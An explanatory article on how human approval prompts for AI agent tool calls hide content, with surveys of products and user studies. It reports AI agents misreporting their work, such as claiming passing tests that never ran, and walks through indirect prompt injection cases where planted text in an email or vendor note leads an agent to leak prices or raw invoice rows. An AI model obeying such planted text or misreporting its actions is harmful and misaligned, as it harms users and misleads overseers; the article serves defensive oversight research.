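# Human approval of AI agent actions when the preview hides content

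## How an approval prompt works and how a preview leaves content out

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by operating other programs. It may search a mailbox, edit a document, run a command or fill in a web form. A language model produces only text, so another program has to send it requests, read its replies and perform the actions they call for. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls that program the harness.

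Many harnesses pause before a step with outside consequences until a person allows or refuses it. The approval prompt is the screen where that person, the approver, makes the decision. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems and found this kind of approval in 15.

Human approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the approver can see and understand the action. Approval prompts often shorten or summarise the action, so a harmful passage may never appear on the screen. Even when it does appear, the approver may not read it or recognise it as harmful. These two failures look the same afterwards, because in both cases a person clicked "Allow" and something bad happened. A better layout can reveal the missing content, but it may not help an approver who overlooks what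 is already shown.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a purchasing manager tells an agent to answer a supplier's email about a delivery date. To fetch the email, the model issues a tool call, which is the exact instruction to a tool with all its arguments. For reading mail, the call might contain just the tool's name and a message number. The harness runs the tool and passes the text of the email to the model. The model drafts a reply and issues another tool call, to the sending tool, with four arguments: recipient, subject, body and attachment. The manager neither chooses the tool nor fills in the arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for offering tools to language models, calls this arrangement "model-controlled".

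In Joshi's account, the model's reply is "a request, not a decision", and the harness determines whether the call may run without approval. Suppose outgoing mail requires approval. Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, the documentation of an agent platform, explains that the agent pauses when it tries to call a protected tool, and the approver gets a request with the tool's name, its arguments and some context. The approver allows or denies the call, and the agent continues with either the tool's result or an error message. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* adds that the software records the pending method and arguments before it pauses, and executes the call only after approval. The software also needs a rule for unanswered requests, which count as declined after two minutes in the dialog from Spring AI Community's *Approve a Tool in Chat (Human-in-the-Loop)*.

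Sometimes the approval prompt never appears. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. The browser console showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. A draft does little harm until someone sends it, but a missing prompt is the extreme case of a short preview because the approver sees none of the action.

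Below the question about the date, the supplier's email contains a passage addressed to any AI assistant that handles the mail. It asks the assistant to include the prices the company pays to competing suppliers. The manager does not know about this passage. The model receives the manager's request and the supplier's email as the same kind of text, and Michael and Roesner remark that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in an email, a document or a web page, and an agent reads and follows them.

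One countermeasure is to mark outside text as data so that the model does not follow instructions in it. Joshi lists this among the rules a harness should keep, and reports that his own harness failed the matching item on his checklist. One harness assessed by its builder is weak evidence about harnesses in general, but the failure is a reason to have a person approve the agent's actions.

In the example, the agent complies. In its reply, it thanks the supplier, confirms the date and, several paragraphs down, lists the competitors' prices. The approval prompt shows the supplier's address, the subject line and the beginning of the body. All of this is correct, and the manager clicks "Allow".

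### What the agent read, what the approver sees, what will run

An approval involves three texts. The source text is everything the agent read before proposing the action: the supplier's email, the price list it looked up, and the manager's instruction. The preview is the version of the pending action that the approval prompt displays. The tool call is what the harness will execute, including the full body.

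The injected passage in the email changes the reply that the agent's tool call sends. An approver could detect this by comparing the email with the reply, or from the reply alone if the harmful part is obvious. In practice, the approver sees only the preview and cannot judge what it leaves out.

The harness can also execute something other than what the approver allowed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, point to earlier work on this problem under the name "approval laundering", and they ask for a fresh check whenever the arguments change after review. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for agents inside companies, stores a snapshot of the tool's name, the parameters and a risk assessment when the call reaches the approval gate, and resumes from that copy once the approver agrees. This is useful, but it doesn't show the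 approver any more of the call. If the approver saw 140 characters of a 2,000-character reply, the snapshot ensures that the same 2,000 characters are sent, including the 1,860 that never appeared on the screen.

The Model Context Protocol gives developers a lot of discretion over what an approval prompt shows. The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification advised that client programs should show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) edition has the same wording. "Should" marks a recommendation, while the same list uses the stronger "must" for servers' duties, such as validating inputs. The 2025 edition also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but the protocol prescribes no particular way of presenting the call. The recommendation to show inputs sets no minimum for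 how much of a long argument a screen has to show, so a developer could read it as satisfied by the first two lines of an email. It also doesn't cover the message the agent was answering, because it applies only to the tool call's inputs.

### Where the preview falls short

The plainest shortcoming is a length limit. A prompt has little room, and a designer may give each field a fixed allowance. If the reply runs to 2,000 characters and the preview to 140, the approver sees

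$$\frac{140}{2000} = 0.07,$$

or 7% of the body. Because the allowance is fixed, the share shrinks as the text grows: the same preview covers 28% of a 500-character note and 1.4% of a 10,000-character report. So the approver learns least about the longest messages, which have the most room for something unexpected. The opening of a business email is also a poor sample of the rest, since it tends to consist of a greeting and a courtesy. An ellipsis at the end of the preview makes matters worse if nothing beside it gives the length of the remainder. Three dots look the same whether twenty characters follow or twenty pages.

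Collapsed fields are a milder case, since the whole text is one click away. Wang and colleagues found some products that start with a summary and show more detail on demand, and they rate this as the highest-resolution presentation in their survey. That rating is fair for what the approver can see, but the detail appears only after a click, and an approver who suspects nothing has little reason to click.

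A preview can also hide whole actions. Joshi describes displays that group several steps into a single row, which keeps the screen compact but hides the model's running commentary. OpenAI's *human in the loop*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software kit, notes that one pending approval can cover a sequence of actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking. The guide tells developers who build their own approval screen to handle both the newer list of actions and an older field that holds only one. If a screen showed only the older field, the user would presumably be approving actions that it did not display.

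Approval prompts often show attachments by name only, as in the main example from Hossain and colleagues. An agent is reconciling invoices from suppliers, and the user has told it to give the outside auditor nothing beyond the totals. Instructions injected through a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The prompt may even show the full argument, since the argument is just the file name. But the name doesn't show what the file contains, and the agent wrote the file under the influence of the injected instructions.

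Some prompts replace the tool call with a description. In MUI's *tool approval*, part of the documentation for a library of interface components, the confirmation card consists of a message and two buttons. The sample message, "Are you sure you want to delete all files?", does not list the files. Cloudflare advises developers to show exactly what the action will do, including all arguments, but the sample approval card in the same guide shows an amount, a free-text description and the requester's name. Teaching examples are short by nature, but a developer who builds on this one starts with a screen that omits most of a longer call. The dialog in the Spring AI Community tutorial instead shows the exact arguments the model generated, which gives the approver a chance to catch a wrong path, a bad amount or an unintended recipient.

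The reliability of a description depends on who wrote it. When ordinary software fills in a template from the call's arguments ("Send email to X, subject Y"), the description is incomplete but accurate, provided the template is sound. A description written by the agent is less reliable because the model has also read the planted instructions and may describe a harmful call in calm, reasonable terms. Joshi's rule is therefore that approval requests should put the harness's own reason first. Hossain and colleagues go further and say the approver should see the actual tool, file and recipient as a separate monitor recorded them, not the agent's paraphrase. Even without an attack, agents' automatic summaries of long sessions often leave out content the user needs, according to *AgentClick* (2026), which presents a review screen for agents that work in a text terminal.

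Finally, the prompt usually leaves out the source text. It covers the next action, so the supplier's email is elsewhere, possibly where the approver wouldn't think to look. According to *AgentClick*, current agent systems by default show a result and hide the tool calls, retries and intermediate decisions behind it. AgentClick's own email screen shows the full incoming message, the draft reply and the final confirmation together. On such a screen, the purchasing manager could notice the odd passage addressed to AI assistants before reading the reply.

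How much this omission matters depends on the kind of harm. Hossain and colleagues separate *local* violations, which are evident from the proposed call and its arguments, from *cumulative* ones, which a person can recognise only by relating the call to earlier events. The leaked price list is local, because anyone at the company who reads the whole reply can see that it does not belong there. The auditor's file is cumulative, because a reviewer who opened report.csv would see ordinary invoice rows and would have to remember that the user had asked for totals only. Adding the complete history to the prompt would show the evidence, but the approver would still have to work out which earlier steps bear on this one.

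### A chain of four conditions

For an approver to stop a harmful request because of what is wrong with it, four things have to happen in order. The telling content, meaning the part that gives the harm away, has to be visible. The approver has to read it, recognise it as harmful, and then refuse. Each condition presupposes the one before, so the chance that all four hold is a product of conditional probabilities:

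$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{visible}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{visible}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{refused} \mid \text{recognised}).$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, with "read" meaning "visible and read", and so on, so it does not assume that the four conditions are independent. It leaves out lucky refusals, where an approver turns down a harmful request for an unrelated reason or turns down everything.

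Now put in some figures. They are invented, and serve only to show how the product behaves. Say the telling content is visible in 40% of harmful requests, that approvers read it half the time when it is visible, recognise it half the time when they have read it, and refuse nine times in ten once they have recognised it:

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.09.$$

Approvers allow 91% of harmful requests, a share called the unsafe approval rate, though none of the four figures looks disastrous on its own.

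A visibility of 0.4 may seem odd next to a preview that covers 7% of the text, but the two are compatible. Suppose the telling content is a short phrase that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the body. Then it lies within the preview about 7% of the time. If approvers open the full text in 35% of the remaining cases, visibility comes to $0.07 + 0.93 \times 0.35 \approx 0.40$. Nearly all of it comes from people who click, and hardly any from the preview itself. (The assumption of equal likelihood is generous, for the reason given above about greetings.)

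Full-content display means that the approval prompt makes every argument of the tool call readable before the decision. For a harm that is evident from the call, this raises visibility to 1. If nothing else changed, the product would rise to 0.225. But something else probably does change, because the approver now faces 2,000 characters where there used to be 140, and people skim long texts. Say the chance of reading the telling part falls from 0.5 to 0.3:

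$$1 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.135.$$

| Display (all figures invented) | Visible | Read | Recognised | Refused | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated preview | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Full text, reading unchanged | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Full text, reading falls | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Full text, reading falls steeply | 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0675 |

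In this example, full display increases the share of harmful requests caught by half, but approvers still let through more than 86 in 100. With the truncated preview, visibility times reading is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so full display does better if approvers read the part that reveals the harm more than 20% of the time, and worse if they read it less often. Whether real approvers read that often is an empirical question. Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals with fuller prompts, which is evidence against a collapse in reading, at least among volunteers who answered a dozen prompts each. People who answer dozens a day may read less because of approval fatigue (the decline in attention as prompts repeat).

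There is still a strong case for full display, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. If visibility is 0.4, even a perfect approver can stop at most 40% of harmful requests, and training and warnings cannot raise that limit. With full display, the remaining factors set the limit.

Printing every argument in full does not always show the approver the content that matters. In the case of the auditor's file, that content is the relation between the attachment, the rows it came from and the user's restriction. Only the attachment's name is an argument of the call, so printing the arguments in full would barely raise visibility. Showing the file's contents would help somewhat, but visibility reaches 1 only when the prompt also shows the restriction and the relevant history. That makes the text longer still, so more depends on the approver reading it.

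The chain also leaves out harmless requests. An interface could raise the stopped share to 100% by frightening approvers into refusing everything, so Hossain and colleagues pair the unsafe approval rate with the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless requests that approvers allow.

An approval log records only the final click, not the factors behind it. A stopped share of 9% could come from $0.1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.9$, where a bad preview hides nearly everything from attentive people, or from $1 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.9$, where everything is on the screen but people mostly do not look. Displaying the full content could raise the stopped share to 90% in the first case but would change nothing in the second.

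## What current products show at the moment of approval

How much a fuller display could help depends on how much current products leave off the screen. The broadest survey is a May 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, who argue that the security of AI agents is mainly a problem of how agents and people interact. They examined 59 academic papers, 26 security plugins and the 21 production systems mentioned earlier. For the products, they relied on official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards (safety reports that developers publish with a model) and public incident reports, as of April 2026.

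One comparison of approval mechanisms covers six dimensions, including what needs approval and how much the prompt shows about it. In most products, the approver decides on a single command or call. In others, the decision covers a change to a file, a whole plan, or a wider permission, such as working outside a sandbox (a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage).

The barest approval prompts read "Allow this action?" and give no context. Wang and colleagues think this leaves people "essentially guessing". Many products show the raw text of the command, and a few add a sentence on why the action is risky. For file changes, some products use a diff view, which shows only what would change. For longer jobs, some show an outline plan.

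Wang and colleagues count diffs and plans as the most informative displays, but products use them for file edits and plan approval, which are rare compared with the command-by-command prompts of daily use. The usual prompt is a raw command on one line. That is probably right about default settings, but it is inferred from how products behave out of the box, because they counted products rather than prompts. The classification also rests largely on one person's judgement. Two researchers classified a random fifth of the papers and systems and reconciled their answers, then one classified the rest, with spot checks by the other.

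"Informative" can also mean either that the approver can understand the prompt or that the prompt shows everything that will run. A prompt that shows the raw command `rm -r old_reports` contains the whole tool call, so an approver who allows it by mistake has failed to recognise that it deletes a folder and everything in it. Wang and colleagues note that such prompts let technical users judge the action, but typically not other people. Content is missing only when the command refers to something stored elsewhere. With `python cleanup.py`, the prompt shows the whole command, but the instructions that will run are in the file.

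An agent writes its plan before composing the email or choosing the tool-call arguments, so someone who approves a plan to "reply to the supplier" has not seen any of the reply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that plans leave out fine detail to be easier to understand. Of the two displays they rate as richest, only the diff view shows the approver the actual content.

### Email and documents

The survey covers coding agents more than email, which Michael and Roesner tested directly. They reviewed research proposals for agent permissions and also tried five commercial agents by hand in May and June 2026. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account created for the test, asked them to draft and send an email, and repeated the task under each available setting.

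Michael and Roesner studied when agents ask for approval, not which fields the prompts contain. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to switch this off. In ChatGPT's agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for that browser. The agent opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode required approval at every step for the same mailbox. They also reproduced the Claude chatbot's unapproved draft, described earlier, on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

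Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools* describes the approval prompts in its workplace search and agent product. When a Glean agent is about to change something in another system, a panel shows the target app, the specific record or document if known, and "a short description of what the agent plans to do". The user can click Allow or Cancel. For some tools, such as those that write comments in Jira (a task tracker) or customer records in Salesforce, Allow opens a second screen with the actual text, which the user can read and edit before Glean saves it. Google and Microsoft tools that create documents, emails or spreadsheets have no such preview. Allow runs them at once, and the user can edit the result afterwards in the target app.

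Clicking Allow therefore shows the user the text of a Jira comment but sends an email, so someone used to Jira could reasonably click it expecting to read the email first. Editing afterwards is a fair remedy for a document or a draft, but not for a sent message. With such a panel, the purchasing manager from the earlier example would see the name of the mail program and a phrase describing the reply, but none of its body, compared with 7% in the truncated preview.

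When one request leads to several writes, such as drafting several emails, Glean groups them in a single review with a card for each. Glean says the cards "typically" include the destination app, the recipient or record, the subject line and the full text, "depending on the tool type". The cards for grouped emails may therefore show the body, which the preview for a single email leaves out, but Glean's wording doesn't guarantee it.

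In an earlier version of Glean's page *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions*, the approver confirmed each write separately, and emails and documents had no preview then either. The newer grouped screen can show more text, but its Approve All button lets people approve a whole batch with one click.

In Glean's worked example, an agent drafts a status update in a Google Doc and then posts the link in Jira. Google tools that create documents have no preview, so the user approves the document without seeing its text on the approval screen. The Jira step has a preview, but it contains the link, so the user can approve both steps without either screen showing the text of the update.

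As a workaround, Glean recommends having the agent write out the content in the conversation before the write step. The user can then read that text, but the documentation does not guarantee that the tool call will contain the same words.

The approval screen can also depend on which coding agent the person uses. Glean offers its tools inside several coding agents through a plugin. Cursor and Codex use their own approval prompts for the plugin, while Claude Code uses the plugin's, so people can see different screens for the same pending document.

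The table compares Glean with five other products. The Glean rows follow its current documentation, and the others follow the classification by Wang and colleagues. The last column is partly inferred from the type of display.

| Product and pending action | On the screen | Missing, or behind a click |
|---|---|---|
| Glean: one email or document, through a Google or Microsoft tool | App, record if known, short description | The text |
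| Glean: Jira comment or Salesforce record | The same panel, then the text in an editable preview | The text, until the approver clicks Allow |
| Glean: several writes at once | App, recipient or record, title, typically the full text | The text, if the card for that tool lacks it |
| ChatGPT Actions (calls to outside services) | A question without context | The arguments |
| Manus (a general-purpose agent), default setting | A question without context | The arguments |
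| Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent): command | The raw command | The contents of any file the command names |
| Claude Code: file edit | A diff view | Unchanged parts of the file |
| Devin (a coding agent): start of a job | An outline plan | The tool calls that follow |
| Devin: finished code | A diff view | Unchanged parts of the files |
| GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant), agent mode | A summary | The detail, until the approver expands it |

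The table has no column for the source text because there would be little to put in it. Glean does not list the incoming email or the document behind the request among the contents of its panel or cards, and none of Wang and colleagues' six dimensions covers whether the approver can open the source text.

### What protocol and design guidelines ask for

The July 2026 edition of the Model Context Protocol specification still recommends that client programs show a tool's inputs before the call. It also recommends that they make clear which tools the model can use, visibly signal when it calls one, and ask for confirmation.

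Even when the screen has room for all the inputs, they may not be enough for a person to judge the call, because an input can be a code that stands for something stored on the server. The Model Context Protocol keeps no memory between calls, so a server that needs continuity returns such a code, called a handle, and the model passes it along in later calls. In the specification's example, one call creates a shopping basket and returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the next call uses that code to add an item. The specification's guidance favours codes that reveal nothing about what they stand for, because visible structure encourages guessing.

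That is sensible security practice, but it is awkward for an approver. Suppose a third call pays for the basket, with the code as its only input. A prompt that prints every input in full would display `bsk_a1b2c3` and none of the items the person is about to buy. To show the items, someone has to build a screen that looks up the basket's contents, and the recommendation to show inputs does not cover that.

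Some of the wording in a prompt may come from the tool's supplier, who can include a display title and a plain-language description in the tool's definition. In a blog post on such labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the specification treats them all as hints, which client programs must distrust by default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. The post calls the title "just a display name with no trust implications". That is fair for the software, which identifies the tool by a separate name, but an approver looking at a bare prompt may have little except the title to judge by.

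Amazon Web Services gives more detailed advice in Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025). The approval dialog should describe the change and its possible consequences, list the affected resources by their unique identifiers, and link to them where possible. It should make clear whether the user can reverse the change, and actions with serious or irreversible effects need an additional confirmation. The button should name the action, such as "Delete".

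This suits cloud administration, where an administrator who sees the right server and the right tag has seen nearly all of the action. It works poorly for email, where the nearest thing to an affected resource is the recipient. In the purchasing example, the supplier's address is correct. A prompt can follow the guidelines without showing the text of a message or document.

Even in cloud administration, an assistant may not show everything it proposes to delete. In one sample exchange, the assistant offers to delete a storage bucket, after first deleting "the objects in the bucket if any". It names the bucket but not the objects. This exchange comes before the formal approval dialog, which might make up for the omission by linking to the bucket.

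The sample dialog for adding tags is in the assistant's voice. Its first paragraph begins "I notice your EC2 instance" and tells the user that the change is easy to reverse. Separate fields below it show the server's identifier and the new tags. If the agent writes the paragraph, the approver can check the fields but has to trust the agent about the risk.

### Descriptions written by the agent

The largest body of evidence on how agents describe their own work concerns reports written after a task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. It compared each agent's stated plan and closing report with the log of its tool calls, which totalled 355,942 across all sessions. The harness records the log, so the agent does not control its wording.

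On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log, about one in eleven. This figure mostly measures brevity. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. With those numbers a report cannot cover more than

$$\frac{4}{59} \approx 0.068,$$

or 6.8% of the actions, however accurate it is. "I updated the handler in all twelve files" would count as one.

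Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. The model scored 0.20 on F1, a 0-to-1 measure that combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of actions recovered. The same limit applies here, because four correct guesses about 59 actions score only $2 \times 4 / (4 + 59) \approx 0.13$.

To check accuracy, a human coder searched the log for an action supporting each of 99 agent claims and found one for 36. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such step.

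The two-thirds figure does not represent agents' claims in general, because the 99 claims came from the roughly half that simple matching on file names and commands could not settle, and the sample was spread across a language model's verdicts. A missing action also does not prove a claim false. The language model judged 35% of claims unsupported, but its verdicts agreed so poorly with the human coder's, and favoured the agent so often, that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the figure.

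A description in an approval prompt covers one pending action instead of dozens of finished ones, so there is less need to leave things out, but the same type of error could still occur. Most of the unsupported claims in the hand check named an outcome without the step that would have produced it, and a prompt that reads "tidy up the project folder" does the same. How often such descriptions mislead users is unknown. The sessions were ordinary development work, so they also don't show what agents write under an indirect prompt injection.

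The findings on plans are closer to the approver's situation, because a person who approves a plan is approving the agent's own description of what it will do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted all steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running a command, and measured how far each agent departed from its plan:

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(\text{plan}, \text{log})}{\text{number of planned steps}}.$$

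LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both records in the same order, even if other steps come in between. If the plan is "read, write, run" and the log is "read, read, write", the longest shared series is "read, write", so the divergence is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. The average divergence over 2,646 sessions was 0.36, and agents dropped 28% of their planned steps.

An agent is often right to depart from its plan, and in these sessions such departures did not predict whether the developer later had to change the agent's code. But someone who approved only the plan has not seen the steps the agent substituted.

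When the agent had strayed further from the plan, its report also resembled the plan more closely relative to the log. The index for this is the share of the report's steps that occur in order in the plan, minus the share that occur in order in the log. If the agent in the example reports read, write, run, the index is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, because all three steps occur in order in the plan but only two do in the log. Across sessions, the rank correlation between the index and divergence was 0.55.

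Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. The index can be positive only if the agent departed from the plan, because when the log contains the whole plan in order, any steps the report shares with the plan are also in the log. The correlation therefore overstates agents' tendency to describe the plan instead of what they did, though cases like the tests that never ran do not depend on the correlation.

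Security researchers have also reported prompts whose wording did not match what the product then did. Michael and Roesner reported this for a permission request in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Some research designs do not let the agent word the prompt. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a separate program writes the confirmation.

Product documentation can establish what a prompt is designed to display, but not what people notice before they approve. There is little research on this. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, earlier work on the written guidance developers give their agents offers limited insight into how developers interpret and respond to permission requests during execution. To find out what approvers notice, researchers have to vary the display and count the harmful requests that people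 allow.

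## Experiments that vary what the approver is shown

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval interfaces with 80 volunteers recruited through social media communities. Each volunteer used one interface, with 20 people assigned to each. After two practice rounds, the volunteer allowed or refused 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions across the experiment. Six of the 12 requests were harmless and six broke a restriction the user had set. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and the longest had 12 steps.

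### Four interfaces and one invoice file

The earlier example of the auditor's file shows how the interfaces differ. The user allowed only totals, but report.csv contains raw invoice rows.

The conventional prompt briefly describes the action, such as "send report.csv to the auditor". It omits the user's restriction and any earlier steps.

Another interface also shows the exact arguments of the tool call, but these hardly help here because the call identifies the attachment only by name.

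The chronological log adds the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent has done. One entry records that the agent selected raw rows. The evidence is now on the screen, but the approver has to find that entry, connect it to the file and compare it with the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues designed the remaining interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, themselves. It presents the same facts as the log but arranges them differently. The restriction comes first, in the user's own words. Below it, the file's history appears beside a card showing the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement directly above the buttons connects the history to the card: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The ledger highlights the two log entries behind this statement, and the approver can open them. It does not call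 the request a violation, because that would add a fact missing from the log.

So the exact arguments and the log each add facts, while the ledger only reorganises what is in the log.

### What the volunteers approved

The workload score in the table comes from a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt, and a higher score means more demanding.

| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
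|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Volunteers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the short description and 29 of 120 with the ledger. Adding facts accounted for 27 of the 37 fewer approvals, and reorganising the facts accounted for the other 10. Volunteers also approved seven fewer harmless requests, which suggests they became a little more inclined to refuse in general, but that drop was small enough that most of the change was better judgement.

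The benefit of reorganising is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios. They estimated that the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may make no difference to what people approve.

They give no such interval for the other comparisons, but a rough one is easy to work out. For the short description against the exact arguments, treating every decision as independent, the difference is

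$$0.117 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{120} + \frac{0.433 \times 0.567}{120}} \approx 0.117 \pm 0.126.$$

This interval also barely includes zero. (The same formula gives −19.7 to 3.0 points for the ledger against the log, close to the published interval, so it is a reasonable approximation here.) The difference between the short description and the log is 22.5 points, give or take about 12, so that interval is well above zero. The experiment is good evidence that the arguments, the restriction and the history together reduce unsafe approvals, but much weaker evidence about the arguments alone. Because the log added the restriction and the history at the same time, the experiment can't show which of them had the larger effect.

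People who saw only the short description, without the restriction or the history, still did better than chance. They refused 45% of the unsafe requests but only 8.3% of the harmless ones, so something in the descriptions of the unsafe requests must have looked suspicious. An attacker who writes the injected instructions with the approval prompt in mind would try to remove such hints, so approvers who see only the short description could do worse in practice.

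Showing the restriction may also matter more in the experiment than in ordinary use. The volunteers were reviewing an agent that worked for someone else, so they depended on the screen to learn what that person had forbidden. The purchasing manager in the earlier example gave the instruction herself, so she doesn't need to see it on the screen if she remembers it when the prompt appears.

### Mistakes with all the evidence on the screen

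The log and the ledger both showed the volunteers every relevant fact, yet they still approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests with the log and 24.2% with the ledger. Those approvals were therefore failures to read, recognise or refuse. In the earlier chain of four conditions, visibility is 1 and the other three multiply to about 0.68 with the log and 0.76 with the ledger. These figures are slightly too high, because they include refusals for the wrong reason. The invented example put the same product between 0.07 and 0.225 for full display, so these volunteers were far more attentive than the example assumed.

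Volunteers approved 10 of 40 local violations (those evident from the call itself) with the log and 7 of 40 with the ledger. For cumulative violations, which are evident only in relation to earlier events, the figures were 29 of 80 and 22 of 80. The ledger seemed to help most in the 12-step scenarios, with 13 unsafe approvals out of 60, compared with 20 with the log. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too short to explain a harm that passes through several files. These groups are small and overlap, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

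This breakdown is available only for the log and the ledger, so we can only guess how exact arguments affected each type of violation. They should help mainly with local violations, but two thirds of the unsafe requests in the breakdown were cumulative. The overall drop from 55.0% to 43.3% may therefore understate the value of exact arguments for local violations.

The statements in the ledger were also all correct. A working product would need an automatic monitor to produce them, and the monitor would sometimes be wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether approvers catch deliberately false or incomplete statements.

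### Three studies of an agent's step list

People also check agents on screens other than approval prompts. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, varied the record of an agent's work in three studies of 12 people each. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so there were 28 participants in total, all employees of a large technology firm.

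The researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. The studies tested whether people could tell when the agent's finished work was wrong. They did not test the approvals that Magentic-UI requests before irreversible actions. The mistakes were ordinary errors by the agent, with no attacker involved.

In the opening study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries in between and screenshots alongside. They ran three tasks at once and could intervene or try again, but the final result was still wrong in 16 of 31 attempts: 1 of 9 at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting tuna recipes and 10 of 12 at comparing aquarium ticket prices.

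Participants missed or disregarded problems in several ways. In the failed pizza order, the agent recorded that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this although the cart in the browser contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said that this rather defeated the purpose, but trusted the result anyway.

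Participants also complained that the step list was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter summaries. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. Another, the citation design, was a short text with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The third, the specification, was a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent made, for example that a museum member would bring no guests. The researchers prepared all three summaries by hand, and the full step list remained available.

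| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The ranking is suggestive at best. The detection rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so each design is only three judgements ahead of the next. Each design also had its own set of tasks, and the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. People spent the longest on the specification, which could explain part of its advantage.

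Half of the participants said they accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. This suggests a risk in approving plans, because an agent can make a mistake while carrying out a sensible plan. The participants' reasons also help explain why the flowchart, which focuses on the process, had the lowest detection rate.

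### More confidence, same number of errors caught

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full step list. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant step and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the existing display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could look things up in a browser and had about five minutes per answer.

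When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The claim that the new interface speeds up error finding is based on this difference. It is plausible but not secure, because the 95% interval for the effect includes zero.

Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old, which the researchers do not regard as a meaningful improvement. Counts calculated from their reported averages show that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole difference in accuracy came from the right answers, of which participants mistakenly rejected two with the old interface and none with the new.

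What did change was confidence, which participants rated from 1 to 7:

| Judgement | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Detected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the old interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. This matters because someone who doubts an answer may check it again or ask a colleague. However, the estimate is based on 11 wrongly accepted answers per interface, and its interval only just excludes zero.

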